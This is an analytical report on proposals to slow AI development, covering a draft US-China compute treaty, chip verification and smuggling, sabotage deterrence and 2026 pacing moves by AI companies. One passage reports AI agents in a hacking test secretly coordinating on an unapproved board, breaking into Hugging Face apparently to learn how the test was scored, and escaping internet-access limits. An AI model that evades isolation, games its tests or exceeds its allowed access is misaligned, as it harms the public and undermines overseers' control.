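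Treaties that last may also have required little. The political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in 1996 that countries mostly comply with treaties because treaties require little beyond what the countries would have done anyway. But governments seldom negotiate treaties on problems that solve themselves, as the year-2000 problem nearly did. Treaties therefore tend to cover hard problems, which makes their average record look worse than it should. Nobody knows how far these two biases cancel out.

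Superintelligence also differs from the earlier cases in ways that no sample of past agreements can correct for. DuPont could give up 2% of its revenue, but OpenAI and Anthropic would be giving up the growth their investors are counting on, and their governments would lose tax revenue and military power.

AI also changes much faster than nuclear technology. Nuclear inspectors still look for much the same materials as they did in 1970. But if algorithms keep becoming three to six times more efficient each year, a limit of 10^26 operations would have to fall to between about 10^22 and 4 × 10^23 in five years to keep the same abilities out of reach. The run that trained INTELLECT-1 over the internet was in that range, so inspectors might have to look for projects as small and scattered as that one. A halt would be easier to maintain if it also slowed the search for better algorithms.

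The last difference favours restraint, because a superintelligence might turn on the state that builds it. A nuclear weapon does not usually harm its builder, and a factory that secretly makes CFCs hurts its owner no more than anyone else. If governments believed a superintelligence was dangerous in this way, they would have less reason to cheat than in any of the earlier cases. But the Soviet biological weapons programme shows how weak such a fear can be. Alibek wrote that the programme kept tonnes of smallpox virus, which could easily have spread back to Soviet cities in a war, and the leak at Sverdlovsk killed Soviet citizens. The programme continued for more than a decade after the leak, presumably because the people in charge believed they could control it.

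## Could a few governments restrain everyone else by controlling chips?

If the United States and China both wanted to, they could probably prevent nearly all large training runs for a few years by controlling AI chips. Over decades, chip controls alone would fail, because better algorithms would let a handful of chips do work that now takes thousands. A long halt would therefore also require restricting research, which is harder to police.

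### A treaty run by two countries

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a draft treaty in November 2025 that would replace agreement among thousands of developers with agreement between two governments. An executive council, at first only the United States and China, would make every decision by consensus, and either country could veto the technical staff. Other countries could join and suggest changes, but only the council could amend the treaty. A handful of objectors outside the council therefore could not block it the way a handful blocked the 2026 review of the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

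Countries would have a reason to join, because members would refuse to sell AI chips or chip-making machines to non-members. Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the chips, could accept inspections without formally signing, as it already does for its nuclear plants.

The main rules concern how much computing anyone may use. An H100-equivalent is the speed of one Nvidia H100 chip.

| Activity | Rule |
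|---|---|
| Training a model with more than 10^24 operations | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10^23 operations | Banned |
| Training with 10^22 to 10^24 operations | Needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors, and may use only approved methods |
| Training with fewer than 10^22 operations | Free |
| Keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents together | Allowed only at declared, monitored sites |
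| Running existing models | Allowed |

Sixteen H100s take about a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24, so somebody who stays under the chip limit can't easily carry out a banned training run. Few hobbyists own more than 16 such chips. The technical staff could also exempt work such as self-driving cars and medical technology.

Scher and colleagues set the ban's threshold low because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it. DeepSeek-R1, a leading open model of early 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train, so the treaty would have banned it. Other proposals are much more permissive. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares four proposals with numerical limits, and their bans start at 10^24, 10^25 and, in two cases, 10^27 operations. From what outsiders know of Anthropic's training runs, a limit of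 10^27 might not have stopped any Claude model released in 2026.

Even the strictest limit is weaker now than when Scher and colleagues proposed it. If algorithms became three to six times more efficient over the following year, training a model as good as DeepSeek-R1 would now take between 0.7 and 1.3 × 10^24 operations, which the limit might allow.

The treaty therefore also restricts research that would make general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train, help people train models outside monitored sites, or improve AI chips. The technical staff would decide which research to ban and which only to monitor. Nobody could fund, publish or teach the banned research.

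Members would first respond to a violation with trade sanctions, asset restrictions and visa bans. As a last resort, they could sabotage, seize or bomb the data centres involved, and other members would agree not to treat this as aggression. A country could leave after a year's notice, but it would have to give up its large chip clusters and would still face attack if it then worked towards superintelligence.

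Scher and colleagues acknowledge that no government is ready to sign this agreement, so they sketch a path in stages. The United States and China would start with a joint declaration, including a promise not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals and other vital systems. They would then set up secure lines between officials, make yearly confidential reports on data centres, and give advance notice of large training runs. After that, they would test ways of checking each other before the limits took effect. The early steps require little of either country, but they carry a risk found in models of AI races, where learning that a rival is close behind can make a leader cut precautions.

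The halt would last until people could build superintelligence safely. One possible condition for lifting it is that alignment research has had years of success. Scher and colleagues think this could take decades.

### How could anyone check?

Verification is how parties check that others keep an agreement. For chips, this means tracking new ones, finding existing ones, and making sure that monitored ones do only permitted work. Koopmanschap and Barten treat these three parts separately.

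New chips are the easiest to track because so few factories can make them. Inspectors could record each chip at the factory and follow it through packaging and shipping to a monitored site. If a factory refused inspection, members could cut off its supplies of machines and memory. China's growing chip industry makes this harder, but Beijing would be one of the two governments in charge.

Existing chips are more of a problem. To find them, governments can check sales records, look for unusual electricity use, study satellite images, inspect suspicious buildings and require owners to report their chips. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them, using mostly public information. It has matched only 15% of the chips to particular buildings, though it limited its search to large sites. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that around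 a million chips might remain unaccounted for after a more thorough search.

How much this matters depends on how many hidden chips are in one place. The times below assume that each chip performs about 10^15 operations per second, which is Scher and colleagues' optimistic rate and two and a half times the rate in the earlier cost estimates. The last column combines Scher and colleagues' judgment with Koopmanschap and Barten's.

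| H100-equivalents | Time for 10^24 operations | Time for 10^26 operations | How easy to find |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | Very hard to hide |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 4 months | Usually visible, unless the owner hides it |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 3 years | Uncertain |
| 100 | 4 months | 32 years | Difficult |
| 16 | 2 years | 200 years | Very difficult |

A hidden group of 1,000 chips could exceed the treaty's limit in under two weeks, but it would need about three years to complete a training run of 10^26 operations. The low limit is useful even if inspectors can't enforce it perfectly, because someone could break it and still be far from the frontier. Hidden groups of 10,000 or more chips are much more dangerous, and Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could completely rule them out if a government were determined to hide them.

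Inspectors also have to tell training from ordinary use. Training requires chips to exchange much more data than answering users' questions does, so limiting the speed of connections between chips would make large training runs impractical without stopping most services. Operators could declare what their chips were doing, and inspectors could rerun a sample of the declared work to check that the results matched. Cameras and measurements of power and heat would provide more evidence.

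People could also reveal a secret project, since it would need researchers, electricians, suppliers and guards, any of whom might talk. The draft treaty offers whistleblowers and their families asylum, and lets inspectors interview researchers and check where they work. Scher and colleagues estimate that leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. An intelligence agency would probably notice if several hundred well-known researchers stopped publishing and moved to the same town.

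The draft's rules for surprise inspections have a serious weakness. A country must open a suspected site within 24 hours, but only after the executive council approves the inspection by consensus. The United States and China both sit on the council, so either could block an inspection of itself, which would make the two countries with the most chips the hardest to inspect. Blocking an inspection would look suspicious, though, and each country would still have its spies and satellites.

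A government could also break the treaty openly. Data centres would keep running under supervision, and a government could use one with 100,000 chips to perform 10^26 operations within 12 days of expelling the inspectors. Scher and colleagues point out that destroying all AI chips and the factories that make them would lengthen this to perhaps a decade, but the world would lose the AI services it already uses. They chose to keep the chips and rely on the threat of force. Alternatively, each side could install switches that can permanently disable the other's chips.

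### What is ready, and what is still research?

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) concluded that, as of July 2025, states could not yet verify compliance with rules about computations in data centres, but could do so after five years of serious effort. Harack and colleagues deliberately made pessimistic assumptions, including that developers could spread training across many small sites and that armies would insist on keeping their secrets. Their scheme would put simple, single-purpose monitoring devices in data centres. A separate data centre that both sides had inspected would then analyse the results without revealing what else the chips were doing.

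*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes more than 20 verification mechanisms and groups them into six layers, each with a way to do every part of verification. States could combine layers so that one might catch what another missed.

Progress since then has been real but modest:

- Measuring electricity use can already reveal large clusters. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that it can't by itself distinguish AI training from, say, climate simulation, and that nobody has published how often it would raise false alarms.
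- *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes monitoring the connection between a data centre and the outside world, which avoids having to fit a device to every chip. It leaves open how to judge whether the work an operator declares is allowed.
- Chips that report their own location or activity would make inspections less intrusive. Scher and colleagues expect versions that could resist a capable state to take two to five years to develop.

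Barnett wrote in *The Closing Window* (August 2026) that tools for monitoring chips were still prototypes and demonstrations that could not yet withstand attacks by a state. Five years from Harack and colleagues' report is 2030, but some forecasters expect superhuman AI researchers in 2027. Anyone who takes those forecasts seriously would have to start a treaty with cruder methods.

Governments can already use cruder methods, such as counting chips, stationing inspectors in data centres and installing sealed cameras. The International Atomic Energy Agency runs more than 1,400 cameras at nuclear sites. Where inspectors can't tell what chips are doing, the draft treaty requires the owner to turn them off, which is easy to check. A treaty could therefore begin before the better tools were ready, but at first people might lose many harmless AI services.

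No tool can prove that somebody has deleted a model. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Ordinary training also leaves copies on many chips. Barnett also notes that a model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. Once a dangerous model exists, governments would therefore have to watch small clusters as well as large ones. This makes chip controls much more useful before anyone trains such a model than afterwards. Barnett counts models that could automate AI research as dangerous, and companies are already trying to build them.

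### What does smuggling show?

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but smugglers have evaded some of those controls. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate on December 3, 2026, that he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026). According to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026), this was the first time he had acknowledged that Nvidia's advanced chips had been smuggled to China. In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he described a new Nvidia system for detecting smuggling but said no company could stop smuggling alone.

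Nobody has given a reliable public count of the chips smuggled into China. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations writes in *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2026) that Huang could not or would not say how many chips had gone to China. In 2025, Scher and colleagues put the number at 100,000 to 1 million H100s, without giving a source. Even 100,000 would be enough for a frontier training run if somebody gathered them in one place, but smuggled chips are probably scattered among many buyers.

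Much of the Senate hearing concerned Megaspeed, a company in Singapore. McGuire, drawing partly on reporting by the *New York Times*, writes that Nvidia certified it as a cloud provider in November 2023, when it had no customers and very little money. It later raised billions of dollars and spent them on AI chips. Sellers didn't need a licence because the company was Singaporean on paper. Investigators want to know whether it was a front for Chinese buyers and whether it diverted chips to China. Huang testified that he had not believed it was diverting any.

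Chinese developers can sometimes use American chips remotely instead of bringing them into China. Senator Tim Scott mentioned reports that they were doing this with chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (*Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, Hendrix, 2026). McGuire reports that a rule issued on November 16 requires licences for exports to those three countries, Indonesia and Brazil. The rule also bars China from renting large quantities of chips it isn't allowed to buy.

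This record is evidence against chip controls, but a joint treaty would work differently. Export controls are meant to keep chips from a country whose government wants them. Under the treaty, China's own police would search for smuggled chips, and the council could cut off any country that let them through. But there are few honest records of smuggled chips, so even if China declared every chip it could find, the United States might not believe it.

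Export controls may also make a later treaty harder to verify. They give China a strong reason to build its own chip industry, and new AI chips are harder to track when they are made in more places. But export controls could also help inspectors by reducing the number of chips in unknown locations.

### Could the threat of sabotage work without a treaty?

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google CEO Eric Schmidt and Meta's AI head Alexandr Wang argue that rival powers may restrain each other without an agreement. They reason that a country rushing towards superintelligence endangers its rivals whether it loses control of the system or uses it against them. The rivals therefore have good reason to sabotage the project first, which should deter any country from starting. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear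 doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and believe it already describes the position of the leading AI powers.

Sabotage could range from secretly corrupting a training run to bombing a data centre. To keep such a standoff stable, Hendrycks and colleagues recommend that states spell out how they would escalate, let others see into their data centres, and build those data centres far from cities. They also recommend keeping chips and model weights away from terrorists and small hostile states, which threats of sabotage might not deter.

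This partly answers Hunter Ash's argument that a country can't retaliate once its rival has a superintelligence. The country could act beforehand if it knew about the project in time.

Knowing when to act is the biggest difficulty. A missile launch is a clear event, but AI improves gradually, and nobody knows which training run would be decisive. Barnett says the field has no way to recognise a point of no return before passing it. If a government sets its red line too early, it will be threatening to attack ordinary commercial work, and its rivals may not believe the threat. Sabotage may no longer help if the line is set too late. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves say that technical work alone can't solve the problems of defining these thresholds, signalling intentions and watching rival projects.

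Escalation is just as worrying. Scher and colleagues cite the American and Israeli attacks on Iran's nuclear programme and the American bombing of Iraq in 1998 as precedents for using force, but neither Iran nor Iraq had nuclear weapons. An attack on a data centre in China or the United States could start a nuclear war, and a government that expected one might hide its chips or rush to finish before the attack. Hendrycks and colleagues also recognise that pursuing a breakthrough could tempt rivals to strike while they still can.

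In defence of the idea, sabotage can begin with hacking rather than bombs. States already break into each other's computers without going to war, and a small chance of losing a training run worth hundreds of millions of dollars might make a company more cautious. Nuclear deterrence has also survived many vague threats. But covert sabotage mostly just delays a project, since engineers can repair the damage and start again.

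Sabotage would work better as a backup to a treaty than as a replacement for one. A treaty limit such as 10^24 operations would give both sides the same red line, and inspectors could help show whether anyone had crossed it. A government deciding whether to attack would then have better evidence than its suspicions, and its rival would know how to avoid an attack.

### A short delay or a permanent ban?

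In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that nonproliferation, meaning limits on how many actors can obtain a dangerous capability, is infeasible and makes the world more brittle. They think it is infeasible because the knowledge is already widespread and costs keep falling. Both reasons are true, but falling costs would take some years to make chip controls ineffective.

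The treaty's 16-chip limit gives a rough idea of how long a halt could last. Sixteen H100s running for a year can perform about 5 × 10^23 operations, or 1/200 of 10^26. If algorithms become six times more efficient each year, a group with only 16 chips could match the results of a run that takes 10^26 operations today in three years. If they become three times more efficient each year, it would take almost five. Small projects benefit less from new algorithms, so the real time could be longer, but newer chips would shorten it. A halt of two or three years could therefore hold despite a good deal of cheating, but a halt of thirty years could do so only if it also stopped most algorithmic progress.

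Brittleness is a problem even for a short halt. Kapoor and Narayanan warn that a society relying on nonproliferation may neglect its other defences, leaving it unprepared if a model leaked or an adversary trained its own. They add that restricting AI to a few companies would make many products depend on the same few models, so one flaw could affect them all. This second point applies mainly to schemes that exclude everyone but the leading companies, whereas the draft treaty would stop those companies too.

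Their first point is a good reason to strengthen defences during a halt, and nothing in the treaty prevents that. Scher and colleagues doubt that defences alone would be enough, because some attacks, perhaps including biological ones, may always be cheaper to carry out than to stop.

The treaty would also concentrate power, because two governments would decide who may use large amounts of computing and other countries could not outvote them. The same records that reveal an illegal data centre could help a government watch its critics. Scher and colleagues reply that without a treaty, between one and ten people might end up controlling a superintelligence, which would be worse. That reply is strong if superintelligence is close and controllable, but if it is decades away, the treaty would create dangerous power to prevent something still far off.

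A time limit would help, though governments have often kept emergency powers after the emergency ended. Over decades, the council might become something close to Bostrom's singleton, with two governments at the top and nobody able to correct them. A short halt would need much the same machinery but would give the two governments less time to entrench themselves.

The benefits lost to a halt grow more steadily. People would keep using existing models, so at first they would lose only the improvements. Suppose better AI would have added one percentage point to annual economic growth. After three years of a halt, the economy would be about 3% smaller than it could have been, and after thirty years about 26% smaller. People would also die of diseases that better AI might have helped to cure. Even a small reduction in the chance of extinction could justify a short delay. Justifying a permanent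 ban would require believing that people could never make superintelligence safe, which Scher and colleagues do not claim.

Barnett thinks governments would need some limits on research to restrain AI for more than a few months, since companies could otherwise keep improving their models within the computing limit. At first, officials could focus on the few thousand people at leading companies, many of whom already work under strict secrecy. But about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and millions know the basics. As training gets cheaper, more of them could make a dangerous discovery, so a long ban might eventually require watching university departments and hobbyists. If AI systems could do the research themselves, interviewing people would reveal much less.

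Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea. Governments have kept nuclear weapons research secret for decades, but that work had far fewer civilian uses. Officials may find it hard to distinguish a better medical model from a better general model, and scientists could lose years of useful work because of a mistake. A short halt limited to the leading companies would do much less damage, but it wouldn't prevent discoveries elsewhere.

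Only one objection, that verification is immature, counts more against a short delay than against a long ban. A three-year halt beginning now would end before the tools that Harack and colleagues describe were ready, so it would depend on inspectors, cameras and switching chips off. A longer halt could adopt better tools as they became available.

Ending a short delay could also be dangerous. The treaty allows factories to keep making chips, so companies could restart with much more computing power than they had when they stopped, and AI might then improve faster than if there had been no halt. The council could reduce this danger by limiting annual chip production, which the draft already allows.

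## Have rival companies and governments begun to slow down together?

Rival companies and governments have not yet begun to slow down together. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each held back some of their work for a few weeks, and each published figures that could help its rivals. The American and Chinese governments agreed to talk about superintelligence. But as of early December, no published agreement obliges two developers or two governments to slow down, and the delays so far have probably gained days or weeks.

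### A petition and a break-in

Serious efforts toward a joint slowdown began in July with *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed by 1,386 employees of frontier developers, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. The signatories warned that automated AI research could outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing AI development, but did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

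Critics quickly accused the signers of naivety about China and of wanting rules that would protect their own companies. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) adds the most obvious complaint, that the industry was asking Washington to stop work it could stop itself. Leo Gao of OpenAI offered an answer in his comment on the statement, writing that no individual actor was willing to stop unilaterally. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, said he signed because it would help establish common knowledge that coordination might be needed. Such common knowledge could help if the race is a trust dilemma, but employees can't commit their employers to slowing down.

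The same month, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The agents were taking a test of hacking ability and were supposed to be isolated from each other. METR's investigation in August found that about 1,200 of them had been communicating on an unapproved message board, and that about 700 joined the attack, apparently to learn how the test was scored. OpenAI noticed the message board only after the break-in, although its models had been using it for months during training, according to Don't Worry About the Vase's *The Pacing of the Frontier*. California sued OpenAI in November, calling the attack a foreseeable result of poor safeguards (Los Angeles Times, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*). If such suits succeed, developers will have to pay for more of the damage they cause.

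The break-in did more than the petition to slow anyone down. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the break-in had forced the company to pause its training, and that developers might have to pace AI so that society had time to "harden" its defences (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. SmarterX, a marketing company's blog, describes a two-week pause and gives a second reason for it, early evidence that the coming Astra model might cross OpenAI's own "critical" threshold for hacking.

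Anthropic then temporarily changed its own pace too. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that such changes were a good first step, but the world needed predictable, verifiable pacing by all the leading developers instead of ad hoc decisions. OpenAI paused again in September. 凤凰网's *Anthropic之后，OpenAI也呼吁给AI发展“踩刹车”* (2026), which relays a TechCrunch report, describes the incidents before that pause. In one, an agent got past OpenAI's limits on internet access and used a public chatbot service, which leaked users' images. Others involved unauthorised access to government websites.

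### Amodei's three steps

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for slowing down in September. AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer, and the Hugging Face agents had shown what a badly aligned group of systems might do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

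He had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because nobody could have learned much about dangerous AI from the models of the time. Today's models can deceive, cheat and hack, so researchers have something to study. He believes an extra year or two, if developers used it for alignment, could greatly reduce the risk. His plan has three steps, which need not come strictly in order:

1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators roughly the access its own employees have. They check whether it keeps its safety commitments, and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this at once.
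2. Developers in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments where the law gets in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, with attention to how each side could verify it.

The first step is the most useful one to take alone, because the other two depend on being able to check. METR's assessment of Anthropic that autumn was an early trial of something close to it. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the report, and METR had the right to disclose any removals and whether its findings depended on the removed material. METR quotes Anthropic's explanation that it was removing details "that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a fair reason, and bank supervisors also keep some information confidential. But a rival deciding whether to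 hold back would have to trust METR's conclusions without seeing much of the evidence.

Anthropic has also begun to publish figures on how much of its research is done by AI, how well people oversee its agents, and how it divides its computing power. The company says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it will bring in evaluators from several organisations to monitor such figures.

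Those who replied to Amodei supported him more in principle than in practice. Altman said safety work need not wait for legal permission, and in October he explained to OpenAI's staff three pacing proposals that the industry had discussed. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* predicted that he would soon find pacing difficult, and getting every frontier developer to agree on it even harder. Stephanie Chan, a Google researcher who signed the July statement, says Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, supports having the ability to slow down.

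President Trump was still talking about winning the race that month, though his government also agreed to discuss superintelligence with China. In China, an essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned in November that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. The China scholar Matt Sheehan called this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative outlet (LessWrong, 2026, *Trump on superintelligence*). The essay weakens the claim that Beijing doesn't see the danger, though it isn't a promise to slow down.

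### "We will if you will"

In June, Anthropic had already suggested a global mechanism for slowing down. Fudan University explains that the pause would have depended on well-resourced developers in several countries all stopping under the same conditions, with verification. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* quotes the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa, who thought Amodei really wanted to keep going at full speed.

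Conditional promises suit a trust dilemma well. In the earlier example, a side that holds back only when its rival does gets 5 or 1, never the 0 from holding back alone. Neither side gains by cheating once both are holding back. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side would gain by cheating, so the same promise would need penalties as well as verification.

But two such promises don't start a slowdown, because if each side says it will stop when the other stops, both can keep racing without breaking their word. Somebody has to go first, or they have to agree on a date or event at which both will stop. *Coordinated Pausing*, an earlier scheme, uses failed safety tests as the event. Whenever a model fails tests for dangerous capabilities, its developer pauses related work, and the other developers are notified and pause too. They resume only after someone has analysed the danger and put precautions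 in place.

In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) wants the United States to go first by pausing AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious. It would then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China seemed determined to race regardless, the United States would resume, but as slowly as it could without losing. The risk of pausing first is limited if the pause is short, but it grows if American leaders can't tell whether China is negotiating or playing for time.

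Conditional commitments can also loosen standards. When OpenAI revised its safety framework in April 2025, it said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Suppose five developers all have such a clause, and each independently has a 95% chance of keeping its standards if the others keep theirs. The chance that all five keep them is 0.95^5, or about 77%. In the other 23% of cases, at least one developer lowers its standards and the rest may follow. Without the clause, the other four would usually have kept theirs.

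This matters most for dangers such as theft and misuse, where each careful developer helps even if another is careless. Another problem is that a company that decides for itself whether a rival has defected has a financial reason to conclude that it has. A minimum standard that everyone must meet would limit the damage, as would letting an outside evaluator decide.

Amodei hopes that good practices can spread without any bargain. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes him describing one method. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and after a few such messages those companies tend to take more interest in the practice. Mowshowitz likes the effect but points out that Anthropic is also racing to superintelligence, which pushes others to race. Recruits may be able to spread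 embedded evaluators this way, but they are less likely to spread a delay that would make a company lose its lead.

### Could the companies share a limit?

In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed something more definite. Developers would adopt common limits on how well their models predict text, and would not cross each one until they could understand and monitor AI well enough. The measure is log-perplexity, also called pretraining loss. For a text of N tokens it is

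−(1/N) × Σ ln p

where p is the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. A value of 0.7 means the model is about as uncertain, on average, as someone choosing between two equally likely tokens. Pachocki expects new transformative capabilities at around 0.68 to 0.7 on OpenAI's measure, though he says he doesn't know what they will be.

The proposal came with OpenAI's own figures. Pachocki wrote that publishing them would show competitors more clearly where OpenAI stood, but that the need for shared standards mattered more (Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026)). Kaplan replied within about two weeks, on December 4, by publishing Anthropic's curve. This is the clearest case so far of the two rivals reciprocating, but they exchanged only information, and neither has adopted a limit.

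A shared limit would need a better way to compare models. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, points out that Anthropic splits words into many more tokens than OpenAI does, which lowers its loss per token. Suppose two models predict the same 100 words equally well, with a total loss of 98. A model that splits the words into 140 tokens has a loss of 0.70 per token, while one that splits them into 196 has a loss of 0.50. Measuring loss per character would fix this, as long as everyone used the same text. OpenAI measured loss on private code, which outsiders can't check.

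Cheating is a harder problem. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) note that a model trained never to produce the letter Z would have infinite perplexity on ordinary text but could still be very capable. An auditor would catch that trick but might miss a subtler one. Kaplan adds that loss doesn't capture the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, which teaches a model to solve problems and act as an assistant. Larsen and colleagues think current models could plausibly become superhuman AI researchers through later training alone.

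Companies could also stockpile better methods, as they could under a cap on training compute, and anyone who broke the agreement or stole the methods could catch up very quickly. Larsen and colleagues would still support the limit, because it would gain some time and give developers a standard to improve, but they would prefer to restrict research into better methods as well.

### What does a six-week delay achieve?

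On November 30, in a second essay, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment. No incident prompted the delay. Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making future models more capable. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

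Lifland estimates that the delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. His group at the AI Futures Project uses a computer model of how AI speeds up AI research, and the median is the middle of the wide range of possible futures it produces. He thinks 2 to 3 days is slightly too low.

The answer is small because Anthropic postponed one training run but not its research. A simplified calculation shows the effect. If the new model would have made research 6% faster, working without it for 42 days loses

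42 × 0.06 ≈ 2.5 days

of progress. Engineers can use the six weeks to find better methods, and can apply them when training finally begins. If everyone stopped all research for six weeks, the delay would be about six weeks.

Waiting periods do more, because they apply to every new model.

| Measure | Status | Median delay to a superhuman AI researcher | Median delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
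|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | Anthropic is trying it | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90-day wait | Amodei wants it in law | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months |

These are Lifland's estimates. The first row assumes the wait continues throughout the period of rapid progress. The second assumes it begins in January 2027 and covers even small improvements, which he calls generous. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The delay can be longer than the wait because each late model also delays its successors. But researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse, so even the 60-day wait would cause a much shorter delay than the year or two that Amodei hopes for.

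The 2-to-3-day figure is a good reason not to treat a delayed training run as a slowdown. It is much weaker evidence about whether joint action can work, because Anthropic acted alone. Five companies that all postponed training but continued their research might also gain only a few days, and they could lose even those if a close rival didn't wait. The estimate also leaves out any effect of Anthropic's example on others, and the value of better security, which could keep thieves from handing the model to a less careful developer.

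Some effect of that kind is possible. Hours after Amodei's essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They called for limits, which could rise over time, on how far superintelligence may exceed people, and for proof of adequate safeguards at each capability threshold. They argued that common standards would keep more cautious companies from losing out. But they gave few details and proposed no role for government, and Downes (2026) called the proposal a fancy way of saying there were no limits.

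### What could a longer slowdown cost?

Carlsmith (2026) makes the strongest case for preparing a slowdown, and he takes its downsides seriously. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, he argued in March that anyone who admits there are realistic scenarios in which humanity survives only by slowing down needs a plan for those scenarios. He wants the world to build the ability to slow AI development now, even if it is not yet clear how much to use it. Carlsmith works at Anthropic but was writing in a personal capacity.

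He distinguishes between red lights, which stop progress, and green lights, which let it continue once it is safe enough. Green lights may be harder for countries to agree on, because judging whether the next model is safe could mean sharing the methods behind it. This difficulty applies to OpenAI's thresholds and to most of what developers proposed in 2026, since developers want to continue under supervision instead of stopping. A red light alone would be simpler, but if it could not hold for long, countries would soon have to decide what to permit anyway.

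Carlsmith shares the worries that the draft chip treaty raises about concentrated power, delayed benefits and a sudden burst of progress afterwards. He also fears that international restraint could give authoritarian governments an advantage, and that a badly run slowdown could cause a political backlash without making anyone safer. He still concludes that people should try hard to make restraint possible, since being able to slow down doesn't commit anyone to doing so.

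### Lawsuits, revenue and outsiders

Even the small steps of 2026 brought legal trouble. On September 18, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that their leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement between competitors. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust exemption for safety talks (Associated Press, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*). In November, most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators (*AI & Antitrust*, 2026).

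The suit may well fail, because companies can lawfully reach similar decisions on their own and similar public statements don't prove that they made a deal. It could still make lawyers nervous about meetings where rivals discuss when to stop. A law that made every developer wait would avoid the problem, since obeying it would not be a conspiracy. In his second essay, Amodei calls for such a law, along with compulsory risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators.

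The National Security Agency has also asked both OpenAI and Anthropic to pause research on cryptography and to keep any further work within a small team that coordinates with the agency, according to a *New York Times* report summarised in Ghosts in the Machine's *OpenAI Stalls at $50BN, a Fifth Below Its Own Target* (2026). The request covers only one kind of research, but it is the closest the government has come to seeking a joint pause from the two leading companies.

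Financial pressure discourages companies from slowing down. By the end of November, OpenAI's revenue had been flat for two months at about $50 billion a year, nearly a fifth below its target, according to 虎嗅网's *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026). The company expected to use up $45 billion in cash in 2026, 80% more than it had planned, and had cut its latest fundraising target from $30 billion to $20 billion. It is also preparing to go public in 2027. A company in that position will find it hard to let a rival get ahead, whatever its leaders believe about the danger. It may also welcome a limit that holds back the leading company, so its support for common limits could reflect self-interest as well as concern about the danger.

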